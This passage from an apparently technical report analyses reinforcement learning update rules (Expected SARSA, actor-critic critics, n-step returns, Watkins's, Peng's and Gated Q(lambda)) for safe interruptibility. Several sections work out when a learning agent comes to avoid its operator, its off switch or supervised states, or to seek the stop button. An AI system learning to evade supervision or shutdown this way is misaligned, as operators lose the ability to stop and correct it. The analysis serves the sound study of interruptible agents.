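Software libraries have since added this distinction. Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym, is a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. In older versions, each step returned a single flag, "done", to mark the end of a run, and Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that this flag did not distinguish the task's own ending from a cut-off. Since version 0.26 there have been two flags, "terminated" for endings that belong to the task and "truncated" for cut-offs such as an external time limit. Under the page's definitions, a robot falling over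 is termination, and so is reaching a time limit that is part of the task.

Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* gives the corresponding change in the update. The old target multiplied the next state's value by one minus "done", so any ending set that term to zero. The new target uses one minus "terminated", so a truncated run still bootstraps. The old interface did report time limits, but in a separate dictionary of extra information that programmers had to know to check. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* shows how to recover the old flag by setting "done" to true if either new flag is true, which is convenient for deciding when to reset the environment. This makes the old error easy to repeat, because a program that stores only "done" with its data loses the distinction between termination and truncation that the target needs.

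Anyone who adds a stop button to such an environment must choose whether it sets "terminated" or "truncated". If it sets "terminated", a Q-learning agent learns to avoid the operator, or to seek the operator out if rewards are negative. If it sets "truncated", the agent is indifferent to being stopped, subject to the usual conditions on exploration. Damage that ends the run, such as a robot breaking its own leg, should instead set "terminated", because the agent should learn that no further reward follows.

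A difficult case arises when an operator stops a robot just before it falls down the stairs. "Truncated" is the right flag if the agent should ignore the operator, but the estimated value of standing at the edge then depends on what the agent has learned about the steps beyond it. If the operator always intervenes in time, the agent has learned nothing about those steps. Pardo and colleagues suggest starting runs from randomly chosen states to make such estimates reliable, but for the top of a staircase that is probably practical only in simulation.

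## Expected SARSA: averaging over a chosen policy

SARSA's target depends on a single recorded next action. If an operator forces $b$ on half the visits to $s_2$, the target jumps between two numbers, and only a small learning rate smooths out the difference. Expected SARSA removes this element of chance by averaging the values of all the actions available in the next state, weighting each by the probability that a given policy would pick it:

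$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma \sum_{x} \pi(x\mid s')\,Q(s',x) - Q(s,a)\,\Big]$$

The programmer chooses the policy $\pi$ used in the average. If $\pi$ is greedy, all the weight falls on the highest action value and the update becomes Q-learning. If $\pi$ is the behaviour policy, the target is the average of SARSA's target. Van Hasselt (2011), in *Insights in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that SARSA also fits the formula, with a policy that puts all its probability on the action the agent took next. Langlois and Everitt distinguish virtual SARSA, which takes the next action from the intended policy, from empirical SARSA, which takes it from the executed policy. Each has an averaged counterpart. Applying the same idea over several steps gives the tree backup algorithm.

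### Convergence and variance

*A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* (van Seijen et al., 2009) proves that Expected SARSA converges under the same conditions as SARSA. Those conditions include GLIE, which requires a single policy both to explore and to become greedy. Van Hasselt shows that one policy can explore while another becomes greedy. If the behaviour policy keeps exploring, the table converges to the optimal values when the averaging policy becomes greedy, and to the averaging policy's own values when that policy stays fixed. As with Q-learning, an operator's overrides then don't change the values the table converges to, as long as the program logs the executed actions and every action keeps appearing.

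Expected SARSA and SARSA have the same bias when they use the same policy, because the average of many sampled next actions is the average that Expected SARSA computes directly. Their variance differs. For a given next state, SARSA's estimate of that state's value has an extra variance of

$$\sum_x \pi(x\mid s')\,Q(s',x)^2 - \Big(\sum_x \pi(x\mid s')\,Q(s',x)\Big)^2$$

This is the variance of the action values, weighted by the policy. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and it grows with the amount of exploration and the distance between the action values. If the entries in $s_2$ are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, and the agent picks $b$ 10% of the time, the extra variance is 0.09. If an operator's overrides raise the share of $b$ to 55%, it is about 0.25, so frequent interruptions make SARSA's estimates noisier as well as lower.

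Lower variance allows a higher learning rate. When the environment is deterministic, Expected SARSA can use a learning rate of 1, replacing the old estimate with the new target, whereas SARSA still needs a lower rate to average over the randomness in its policy.

Van Seijen and colleagues tested this on the cliff gridworld, where each move gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. All agents explored on 10% of moves. Over the first 100 episodes, averaged over 50,000 runs, Expected SARSA collected more reward than SARSA and Q-learning at every learning rate, and it did best at a rate of 1. Over 100,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs, Expected SARSA collected the same reward at every learning rate. SARSA came close to that result only at a rate of 0.1. At high rates its values diverged, so it did worse over 100,000 episodes than over 100. The scores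 include rewards collected during exploration, which favours algorithms that take exploration into account.

Averaging over an exploring policy can also mislead an agent. In one of van Hasselt's small test worlds, the agent chooses between a state that leads to a guaranteed reward of 10 and a state with up to 16 actions. In the first version, each of those actions gives a reward of 100 or −100 with equal probability, so each is worth zero on average. Q-learning often chose this state because some of the estimates for its actions were too high by luck, and it used the highest. SARSA and Expected SARSA were less affected, but the problem returned as they explored less and the highest estimate dominated theirs too.

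In the second version, one of the actions always gives a reward of 20, which makes the risky state the right choice. Q-learning and SARSA did better than Expected SARSA here. Averaging over early, nearly random actions made Expected SARSA's estimate of the state too low, and exploration faded so quickly that the agent often didn't return enough to correct it. An agent whose average includes interruptions can learn to avoid a state in the same way if an operator often interrupts it during its first few visits.

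### Three averages in the two-state world

Suppose the table holds $Q(s_2,a) = 2$ and $Q(s_2,b) = 1$, the operator forces $b$ in $s_2$ with probability $\theta = 0.5$, and the agent explores at a rate of 0.2. With two actions, it intends $b$ on 10% of visits. After the overrides, it carries out $b$ with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$. The value of $s_2$ is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{greedy policy:}\quad & 1 \times 2 + 0 \times 1 = 2\\
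\text{agent's own exploring policy:}\quad & 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.9\\
\text{executed policy:}\quad & 0.45 \times 2 + 0.55 \times 1 = 1.45
\end{aligned}$$

These numbers hold the two entries for $s_2$ fixed. The table below also gives the values of the two actions in $s_1$ after the updates converge, using the rewards of the two-state world and assuming that the program logs executed actions. All of these figures were calculated for this report.

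| Policy in the average | Probability of $b$ in $s_2$ | Value of $s_2$ (entries 2 and 1) | Settled value of $a$ in $s_1$ | Settled value of $b$ in $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Agent's own exploring policy | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.93 | 1.86 |
| Executed policy | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.67 | 1.79 |

The robot goes to $s_2$ under the first two averages and stays in $s_1$ under the third. Interruptions therefore affect Expected SARSA only to the extent that the policy in its average includes them. Averaging over the agent's own exploring policy accounts for exploration but not for the operator's override, even though most people would call this version on-policy. An average can also include the override but leave out exploration, which gives $s_2$ a value of 1.5.

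In practice, programs probably ignore the operator by default. To compute the average, a program needs the action probabilities in advance, and it already has those of its own $\varepsilon$-greedy rule. To include the operator's overrides, someone would have to specify how often they happen and which action they impose. SARSA needs no such model because it updates from the logged actions, which include the overrides.

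It also matters which action the program logs. If it logs the intended action, the entry for $a$ in $s_2$ already includes the reward lost in interrupted visits, so averaging over the executed policy as well would count the operator's interruptions twice. In the example, the entry for $a$ would have an average reward of 0.5 and a weight of 0.45, so the estimated reward in $s_2$ would be 0.225 per visit instead of the 0.45 that the robot collects. The interruption weight would be 0.775 instead of 0.55.

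### Self-changes

Expected SARSA accounts for a higher exploration rate only if the averaging policy includes it. Suppose something in $s_2$ raises the robot's exploration rate there from 0.2 to 0.9, much as the whisky does in Leike and colleagues' gridworld. The robot now picks $b$ on 45% of visits. If the code uses the current rate when averaging, the value of $s_2$ with the same two entries is 1.55, and once the updates settle the robot prefers to stay in $s_1$. If the code uses the old rate as a constant, the value remains 1.9 and the robot keeps going to $s_2$, where its average return is much lower than that value.

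An agent that averages over its own policy, at its current exploration rate, should therefore avoid the whisky and still leave the off switch alone, if the program logs the executed action. Virtual SARSA behaved differently in Langlois and Everitt's whisky experiment because they treated the drunken moves as an outside modification, so it sampled from the sober, intended policy. The prediction follows from the Expected SARSA update but hasn't been tested in either gridworld. It also requires the agent to observe whether it has drunk the whisky, since otherwise the drunk and sober states share a table entry.

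Damage is harder to include because the probability that a worn gripper slips isn't part of the agent's policy, so an average over that policy leaves it out. If a designer can estimate the slip rate, however, the program can add it to the average. For the robot whose operator forces $b$ on 60% of visits and whose gripper slips on 20% of the rest, the program can log the executed action every time and put a 20% chance of $b$ into the average. This gives $w = 0.2$ and a value of about 1.87 for the route through $s_2$, the same as logging the two causes differently. The program no longer has to work out what caused each $b$, but somebody must measure the slip rate on visits when the operator isn't involved and update it as the gripper wears.

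### Actor-critic algorithms with replayed data

Robots and other machines often have continuous actions, such as how much torque to apply to a joint, so a program can't list them all to compute an average or find the highest value. Three widely used deep algorithms solve this with two kinds of neural network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their values. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), its successor TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) and soft actor-critic (SAC) all train the critic on steps from a replay buffer.

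The target for the critic is essentially Expected SARSA's, except that the average comes from evaluating one action that the actor would choose now:

$$y = r + \gamma\, \hat Q(s',\tilde a'), \qquad \tilde a' \text{ chosen by the actor in } s'$$

DDPG's actor always picks the same action in a given state, so evaluating the critic once gives the exact average. SAC's actor is random, so one sampled action gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. In both cases the buffer needs to hold only the state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the task ended. The target doesn't depend on the next action actually taken, so it doesn't change if an operator overrides the agent in $s'$. As in Q-learning, forced actions don't affect what these critics estimate, provided the program logs the executed actions. However, they estimate the value of the actor's current policy rather than the best possible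 one, so although they can learn from off-policy data, the policy they evaluate is close to the agent's own behaviour.

The three algorithms treat exploration differently. DDPG adds random noise to its actions while it collects data but leaves the noise out of the target, so, like Q-learning in the cliff world, it doesn't account for its own slips. TD3 adds a little noise to the target action to stop the actor from exploiting sharp errors in the critic. The programmer sets the size of this noise separately from the exploration noise, so doubling the exploration noise would leave the target for a given step unchanged, as in DDPG. TD3 also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which counteracts the upward bias that comes from choosing actions with high estimated values.

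SAC explores by sampling from its actor, so its target includes the effects of its own exploration. If the actor becomes more random, the next update reflects the change, even for steps that the agent collected long before. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness, which counteracts the value lost to exploratory actions. With the two entries for $s_2$ and a policy that picks $b$ 10% of the time, the value is $1.9 + 0.325\,\beta$, where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus and 0.325 is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.31, the exploring policy has a higher value in $s_2$ than always taking the better action. A designer who wants an agent to avoid states where its own random actions lower the return therefore has to consider the bonus as well as the average.

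None of these targets accounts for noise added after the actor chooses an action. If the motors of a robot trained with SAC jitter, the critic's estimate of the next state's value still uses the actor's own action distribution. The robot can learn about the jitter only through the rewards and next states that follow the logged action, and only if the program logs the command it sent.

### Putting lost control into the target

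An average over a chosen policy can also include a takeover that has never happened. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning robust policies when losing control*, do this for systems such as power grids, in which a hacker or a faulty component may occasionally seize part of the controls. The designer supplies the probability $\kappa$ of losing control and a rule for what the other controller would do. Their main case is an attacker who picks the action with the lowest value. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, give the resulting values of the next state for a single agent:

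$$\text{Q}(\kappa):\quad V(s') = (1-\kappa)\max_x Q(s',x) + \kappa \min_x Q(s',x)$$

$$\text{Expected SARSA}(\kappa):\quad V(s') = (1-\kappa)\sum_x \pi(x\mid s')\,Q(s',x) + \kappa \min_x Q(s',x)$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, the value of $s_2$ in the running example is 1.5 under Q($\kappa$) and 1.45 under Expected SARSA($\kappa$). The latter equals the value under the executed policy because the operator happens to force the worse action in that state. With two actions, a 10% chance of attack in Q($\kappa$) gives the same target as a 20% exploration rate in ordinary Expected SARSA, since both put a weight of 0.1 on the worse action.

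The agent learns to avoid states where losing control would be damaging, even if no attack occurs in training. This is useful against a hacker, but if a designer modeled the human operator in the same way, the robot would learn to avoid $s_2$, and thus supervision, even if the operator had never pressed the button. Ordinary Q-learning is the special case $\kappa = 0$.

The 2019 paper extends the average to any number of controllers, each with a probability of being in charge that may depend on the state. For example, a controller that acts at random represents random failures. For a constant $\kappa$, Klima and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the optimal values under the assumed model, with a fixed exploration rate for Expected SARSA($\kappa$). Maxima, minima and weighted averages can't increase the largest difference between two tables of values, and discounting shrinks it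 at each update, so the updates lead to one set of values. If $\kappa$ shrinks to zero, both methods converge to the ordinary optimal values, provided that Expected SARSA($\kappa$) also becomes greedy while exploring infinitely often. Whether Expected SARSA($\kappa$) converges with a constant $\kappa$ and shrinking exploration is an open question.

In the 2018 experiments, two agents jointly moved through a ten-by-ten grid with puddles. One agent could move right and the other down. Each move gave a reward of −1, and stepping into a puddle gave a reward of −1,000 and ended the run. An attacker could take over one agent at a time. With $\kappa = 0$, the learned path had length 10 and ran close to the puddles. As $\kappa$ increased, the path moved further from the puddles, and its length rose to 13 at $\kappa = 0.01$, 15 at 0.1 and 16 at 0.3.

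Klima and colleagues then trained each method for 50,000 episodes, tested it for another 50,000 with attacks, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Q($\kappa$) performed best, and Expected SARSA($\kappa$) also beat Q-learning, SARSA and ordinary Expected SARSA. At an attack probability of 0.1%, Q($\kappa$) stepped into puddles more often than some of the other methods but still collected more reward, because it didn't take long detours to avoid a very rare event. But Q($\kappa$) needed more training than the on-policy methods. SARSA's results varied widely between runs.

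This comparison favoured the new methods, since they received the true attack probability while the standard ones had no information about attacks. With $\kappa$ fixed at 0.01, Q($\kappa$) remained the best method for attack probabilities up to 5%, and with $\kappa$ fixed at 0.1, it was best at 10% and 20%. A rough estimate was therefore enough, but an estimate several times too high made the agent too cautious.

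The advantage over ordinary Expected SARSA also depended on the environment. In the 2019 paper's cliff world, the new methods sometimes did only about as well as Expected SARSA or SARSA against attacks that began after training. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the small number of safe routes. The detour that SARSA and Expected SARSA learn because of exploration also protects them from an attacker. In a larger puddle world, with more routes of different length and risk, Q($\kappa$) outperformed the standard methods at every attack probability from 0.1% to 20%.

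## Multi-step returns that contain the actions actually taken

In Expected SARSA, the programmer chooses the policy that the target averages over. Multi-step returns remove part of that choice because they put several recorded rewards into the target, and those rewards depend on the actions that the agent, or an operator acting in its place, actually took. Deep agents routinely use multi-step returns, including agents that most people would call off-policy. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (Cetin, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports that, among agents that learn from images, DrQ-v2 uses 3-step returns, SPR uses 10-step returns and DER uses 20-step returns.

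Multi-step returns spread information about rewards faster than one-step updates, which move it back only one state at a time. If a robot gets its only reward after 20 moves, it takes at least 20 rounds of one-step updates before the table entry for the first move reflects that reward. With 10-step returns, two rounds are enough.

### Which actions enter the target

Write $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ for the state, action and reward at time step $t$. (In the running example, $s_1$ and $s_2$ remain the names of the two states.) The ordinary Q-learning target is $r_t + \gamma \max_x Q(s_{t+1},x)$. The program could instead wait one step, record the next reward, and use the estimate for the state after that. Putting off the estimate $n-1$ times gives the $n$-step target:

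$$y_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_x Q(s_{t+n},x)$$

With $n=1$ this is Q-learning. For larger $n$, the target mixes actions from two policies. It doesn't matter how the first action, $a_t$, was chosen, because its value is the one being updated. The behaviour policy, including any overrides, chooses the next $n-1$ actions, $a_{t+1}$ to $a_{t+n-1}$, which affect both the recorded rewards and the state in which the window ends. The greedy target policy chooses only the action in that final state, through the maximum. A 3-step target therefore contains two decisions by the behaviour policy and one by the greedy policy. Researchers call the return uncorrected when nothing in it compensates for the difference between the two policies.

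Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that for $n$ above 1 "it is not clear what is the policy" whose values such an algorithm learns. The policy can be identified if the behaviour policy stays fixed. Kozuno, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning*, write the average update as $(\mathcal T^{\mu})^{n-1}\mathcal T^{\pi}$, where $\mathcal T^{\mu}$ is the one-step update under the behaviour policy $\mu$ and $\mathcal T^{\pi}$ is the one-step update under the greedy target policy $\pi$. Repeating this update gives the value of following the behaviour policy for $n-1$ steps, taking one greedy action, and starting again. The learned values are therefore those of an agent that follows the behaviour policy on two of every three steps at $n=3$, and on 19 of every 20 at $n=20$.

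However, a learning agent's behaviour policy changes because the agent acts on the values it is learning. Kozuno and colleagues list the convergence of uncorrected $n$-step returns as an open question.

### What one forced action costs

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the table holds the exact values of a target policy $\pi$ that always picks the same action in a given state, and that the world is deterministic. Each recorded reward is then the value of the recorded action minus the discounted value of what follows:

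$$r_{t+i} = Q(s_{t+i},a_{t+i}) - \gamma\, Q\big(s_{t+i+1},\pi(s_{t+i+1})\big)$$

If we substitute this into the $n$-step target, the estimate for the final state cancels, and the remaining terms pair up:

$$y_t^{(n)} = Q(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\gamma^i\Big[Q\big(s_{t+i},\pi(s_{t+i})\big) - Q(s_{t+i},a_{t+i})\Big]$$

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) call the sum the off-policy $n$-step bias in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*. Each term is the value of the action the target policy would have taken minus the value of the recorded action, discounted more the later it occurs. The sum is zero when $n=1$ or when every recorded action matches the target policy's. In Q-learning, no term can be negative because the greedy action has the highest value, so the target is either right or too low. For other target policies, a term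 can have either sign, but Yang and colleagues expect it to be positive more often than not because training pushes the policy towards actions with high values.

In the two-state world, consider the 2-step target for taking $a$ in $s_1$. The correct entries for $s_2$ are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. If the operator forces $b$ there, the sum has one term, $0.5 \times (2-1) = 0.5$, and the target is $1 + 0.5\times 0 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.5$ instead of 2. At $\theta = 0.5$ this happens on half the visits, so the target is 0.25 too low on average. The resulting lower estimate for $s_1$ then lowers the next target, where it has a weight of 0.25. If the agent kept using the route, its value would settle at about 1.67, which is also SARSA's value for it.

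Logging the executed action protected one-step Q-learning from the operator, but it doesn't help here. If the lost reward is correctly logged under $b$, the entry for $a$ in $s_2$ stays at 2, but the target for $s_1$ no longer uses that entry. The target includes the reward of 0 directly, whichever action is logged with it.

An operator who ends the run can distort the estimates less than one who steers. Suppose the operator stops the robot as it arrives in $s_2$ and the program records a truncation. The program can then end the window there and use the estimate for $s_2$, which gives an unbiased target of $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton handled time limits this way, shortening the return to the last available step, after finding in preliminary tests that treating a time-out as a true ending could have catastrophic effects on learning.

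### The whisky at n = 1 and n = 3

Rainbow, the deep Q-learning agent that Leike and colleagues tested in their gridworlds, normally includes multi-step returns. They turned these off by setting $n=1$ to avoid what they call "partial on-policy behavior". In the whisky world, for example, they say the agent quickly learns to avoid the flask if $n=3$. They describe Rainbow as off-policy only when it runs without multi-step returns.

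The bias formula explains the observation. Drinking raises the exploration rate to 0.9, so the agent makes the move it intends only about a third of the time (10% by choice, plus a quarter of the random moves). The agent loses a point on every step, so each stray move lowers its return by a point or two by delaying the gold. A one-step target for drinking omits this effect, because it adds the 5 points for the flask to the value of walking straight to the gold. A 3-step target includes two drunken moves, and the estimate at the end of the window includes more of them because it comes from earlier 3-step updates. After enough updates, the agent values the flask roughly as if it would stray on two steps out of three, which is close to the truth.

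Leike and colleagues mention this observation in a parenthesis in their description of the training set-up and give no scores for $n=3$. They don't say what the 3-step agent did at the off switch. Judging by the formula, it would probably learn a lower value for stepping onto the interruption tile, because an interrupted agent stays there and loses a point per step, and two of those lost points would enter the target. Whether the agent would then take the longer route over the button depends on the length of the detour and on how the estimates build up. In any case, the bias that keeps the agent away from the whisky would push it towards the button.

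### Windows of two and three steps

In the two-state world, an agent's sensitivity to interruptions does not rise steadily with $n$. The figures below are this report's own calculations. They assume that the agent takes the greedy action except when the operator forces $b$ in $s_2$ or when the agent explores, and that it explores too rarely to affect the averages.

Let $n=2$ and suppose that the agent currently prefers $a$ in $s_1$. The window that starts with $a$ contains the reward of 1, then the reward in $s_2$, which is 1 with probability $1-\theta$, and then the estimate for $s_1$:

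$$Q(s_1,a) = 1 + 0.5\,(1-\theta) + 0.25\,Q(s_1,a) = 2 - \tfrac23\theta$$

The window that starts with $b$ contains a reward of 0.9. The agent is then back in $s_1$, takes $a$ and earns 1, and the window ends in $s_2$, whose estimate is 2:

$$Q(s_1,b) = 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.25\times 2 = 1.9$$

The second line has no override because it would come at the third action, where the program has already switched to the maximum. The agent therefore keeps preferring $a$ only while $\theta$ is below 0.15.

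Now suppose the agent prefers $b$ in $s_1$. Staying there still settles at 1.8. When the agent occasionally tries $a$, the target averages $1 + 0.5\,(1-\theta) + 0.25\times 1.8 = 1.95 - 0.5\,\theta$, which is lower than 1.8 only if $\theta$ exceeds 0.3.

When $\theta$ is between 0.15 and 0.3, neither preference lasts. At $\theta = 0.2$, an agent that prefers $a$ learns a value of 1.87 for $a$ and 1.9 for $b$, so it switches to $b$. The value of $b$ then falls to 1.8 and that of $a$ settles at 1.85, so it switches back. Taking $b$ first looks better only because it delays the visit to $s_2$ by one step, which moves the override out of the window. Once the agent takes $b$ every time, there is no visit to delay, so $b$ loses this advantage. Switching to $b$ does not improve the real return, which is 1.87 for the route through $s_2$, interruptions included, and 1.8 for staying.

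With $n=3$ the opposite happens. An agent that prefers $a$ keeps preferring it until $\theta$ reaches 0.45, while an agent that prefers $b$ keeps preferring it as long as $\theta$ is above 0.3. Between these values, the agent's preference depends on its history. At $\theta = 0.4$, an agent that has been visiting $s_2$ values $a$ at 1.784 and $b$ at 1.773, so it keeps visiting $s_2$. An agent that has been staying in $s_1$ values them at 1.75 and 1.8, so it stays there. If an operator slowly became more active, the robot would keep using the route until the operator interrupted 45% of visits. It would then return to the route only after the rate had dropped below 30%.

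In both cases the result depends on where the override falls in the window that starts with each action, and a designer can't tell where that is from the value of $n$. Most real tasks don't alternate between two states as neatly as this one, so the effects would probably be less clear-cut there. Kozuno and colleagues prove that another multi-step method, Harutyunyan's Q($\lambda$), can also oscillate, alternating forever between an optimal and a suboptimal policy even when the behaviour policy never changes.

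### Watkins's, Peng's and Gated Q(λ)

An alternative to a fixed window is to blend windows of every length. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the longer ones get. With $V(s)$ for the highest entry in state $s$, the blended target can be written recursively:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\Big[(1-\lambda_{t+1})\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda_{t+1}\,G_{t+1}\Big]$$

At each new state, the target gives weight $1-\lambda_{t+1}$ to the table's estimate and weight $\lambda_{t+1}$ to the return computed along the rest of the recorded path. If $\lambda = 0$ everywhere, this is the Q-learning target, and if $\lambda = 1$ everywhere, it is the full recorded return.

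*Gated Q-learning* (Daley, 2026) shows that two older algorithms, published by Watkins in 1989 and by Peng and Williams in the 1990s, differ only in how $\lambda_{t+1}$ depends on the recorded action. Watkins's version stops at the first action that isn't greedy, while Peng and Williams's never stops early. Daley's Gated Q($\lambda$) lies between them. It multiplies $\lambda$ by a gate $\chi$, also between 0 and 1, whenever the recorded action isn't greedy.

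| Algorithm | $\lambda_{t+1}$ after a greedy action | $\lambda_{t+1}$ after any other action | Cost of one forced $b$ in $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watkins's Q($\lambda$) | $\lambda$ | 0 | 0 |
| Gated Q($\lambda$) | $\lambda$ | $\lambda\chi$ | $0.5\,\lambda\chi$ |
| Peng's Q($\lambda$) | $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ | $0.5\,\lambda$ |

The last column comes from the two-state world. After a forced $b$, the recorded path from $s_2$ is worth $0 + 0.5\times 2 = 1$, whereas the table's estimate for $s_2$ is 2. The target for taking $a$ in $s_1$ is therefore $1 + 0.5\,(2 - \lambda_{t+1})$, which is $\lambda_{t+1}/2$ less than 2.

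Kozuno and colleagues prove that, when the behaviour policy is fixed, Peng's version converges to the values of a policy that follows the behaviour policy with probability $\lambda$ in each state and the greedy policy otherwise. This is the best policy that can be made by such mixing, whereas Sutton and Barto had conjectured in 1998 that the result would be a hybrid of the behaviour policy's values and the optimal ones. The operator forces $b$ on a share $\theta$ of visits, and the learned values include this with weight $\lambda$, so the interruption weight is $w = \lambda\theta$.

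The agent takes the route through $s_2$ as long as $w$ is below 0.3. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, $w$ is 0.25 and the agent takes the route. With $\lambda = 0.7$, $w$ is 0.35 and it does not. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.7 to speed up training therefore also teaches the robot to avoid its operator.

Daley generalises the theorem to any rule for setting $\lambda$ from the state and the action, treating the behaviour policy and the value estimates that define "greedy" as fixed. For the gated version, the result is $w = \theta\lambda\chi$, and for Watkins's version it is 0. The same analysis bounds how fast the error shrinks. If $c$ is the average of $\lambda_{t+1}$ in the state where the agent departs most often from the greedy action, each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most

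$$\beta = \frac{\gamma\,(1-c)}{1-\gamma c}$$

The next table applies these results to the two-state world at $\theta = 0.5$ (own calculations). The multi-step settings in it, except Peng's version at $\lambda = 0.5$, are those that learned fastest in an experiment by Daley.

| Algorithm | Interruption weight $w$ | Value of $a$ in $s_1$ | Value of $b$ in $s_1$ | Bound on the share of error left after one round |
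|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | 0 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.50 |
| Watkins's, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.34 |
| Gated, $\lambda = 1$, $\chi = 0.45$ | 0.225 | 1.85 | 1.825 | 0.22 |
| Peng's, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 1.83 | 1.82 | 0.33 |
| Peng's, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 0.35 | 1.775 | 1.8 | 0.23 |

The gated agent has a better speed bound than either version of Peng's algorithm, but it still goes to $s_2$ until $\theta$ passes two thirds. Watkins's version learns values that don't depend on the operator, but it learns them more slowly because every override cuts the return. If the operator intervened on every visit to a state, no return would continue past the override, and the update there would be the same as in one-step Q-learning.

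Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility requires $\theta$ to rise towards 1, so $w$ approaches $\lambda$ for Peng's algorithm and $\lambda\chi$ for the gated one. In the two-state world, $w$ below 0.3 would still be safe, but this threshold depends on the reward for the alternative. If staying in $s_1$ gave a reward of 0.99 per step instead of 0.9, the agent would give up the route once $w$ exceeded 0.03. For any positive $w$, some rewards make the agent avoid its operator, so neither algorithm satisfies the definition in every world. Of the three algorithms, only Watkins's has the same fixed point as Q-learning.

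This protection also depends on a correct log, because both Watkins's rule and the gate check whether the recorded action was greedy. If the operator forces $b$ but the program logs the agent's intended greedy action $a$, the recorded action passes the check. The lost reward then counts in full against $a$, as it does in one-step Q-learning with the wrong log.

The single parameter also has the same effect whether an operator or damage changes the agent's actions. If a gripper that slips on 60% of visits replaces the operator, the route through $s_2$ is really worth 1.6, less than staying. Peng's algorithm with $\lambda = 0.7$ has $w = 0.42$ and correctly stays in $s_1$. The gated agent from the table has $w = 0.27$, values the route at 1.82 and keeps using it. Increasing $\lambda$ or $\chi$ would correct this mistake but make the agent more averse to the operator by the same amount. An Expected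 SARSA agent can avoid this trade-off, because the programmer can include the slips in its average and leave out the overrides.

### Why practitioners accept the bias

Most of the case for uncorrected returns is empirical. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton compared several multi-step methods on the mountain car task, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. They chose a small task so that they could run each setting 100 times. The agents resembled DQN, the original deep Q-network, and explored on 10% of steps. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means the car escaped sooner.

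Over 500 episodes of training, Q-learning averaged −350.88 with $n=1$ and −153.80 with $n=20$. At $n=20$, Retrace, which gives less weight to recorded actions the target policy would rarely take, averaged only −235.83, and tree backup −243.15. Q-learning's advantage over Retrace came mainly from early training. Over the first 50 episodes, 20-step Q-learning averaged about −305 and 20-step Retrace about −836, while over the last 50 they were close, at about −128 and −137. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton had expected very long windows to hurt performance, but $n=20$, the largest value they tried, had the best overall score for every method.

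They also tested a correction on one-step SARSA with replayed data, weighting each sample by how much more or less likely the current policy was to take the recorded action than the policy that generated it. This lowered the overall score from −308.92 to −829.33. The correction helped in the first 50 episodes, however, so they suggest that an algorithm might use it early and then drop it.

Uncorrected returns were also more robust to infrequent updates of the target network, a copy of the value network used to compute targets. When the program updated this copy every 2,000 steps instead of every 500, the average score of 20-step Q-learning fell by about 9 points and that of Retrace by about 118. A stale copy probably harms Retrace more because Retrace uses the copy at every step of the window, while uncorrected $n$-step Q-learning uses it only at the end.

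Daley's experiment used a much simpler task, a row of 19 states with a reward of −1 at the left end and +1 at the right. The agent moved left or right at random and had to learn the optimal values from that experience. Daley tried 21 values each for the learning rate, $\lambda$ and the gate $\chi$, ran all 9,261 combinations with 300 random seeds each, and measured how much of the initial error disappeared over 500 steps. The best setting, a learning rate of 0.95 with $\lambda = 1$ and $\chi = 0.45$, learned significantly faster than the best versions of Watkins's and Peng's algorithms. Gates between 0.2 and 0.6 all did well.

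The short run was deliberate and favours the biased methods. Daley notes that with enough training Watkins's version would do best, because its error eventually goes to zero and the others' does not. The experiment covers one small task without a neural network, and it doesn't include Retrace. Daley also outlines an $n$-step version of the gate for agents like Rainbow but doesn't test it. In the two-state world with $n=2$ and $\chi = 0.45$, it would reduce the effect of one forced action from 0.5 to 0.225.

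Experiments on larger tasks support the same conclusion. Kozuno and colleagues added several multi-step methods to TD3 and trained them on simulated robots, with five seeds per task. On the standard tasks, Peng's algorithm was consistently among the best two, while Retrace generally did much worse. On versions with sparse rewards, Peng's algorithm beat every other method on all the tasks shown. *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning* (2020) explains the pattern by how fast errors shrink. Uncorrected returns multiply the error by at most $\gamma^n$ per round, whereas Retrace often cuts its returns short and so shrinks errors more slowly. Cetin and colleagues give another reason, which applies to learning from images. When rewards are rare and small, the value network tends to fit its own initial random estimates, and a longer return puts more real reward into the target.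 In one of their tests, on 15,000 steps of random behaviour, 10-step returns raised the score of an otherwise failing agent from 9.2 to 36.5, though scores varied widely between runs and a different remedy reached 86.5.

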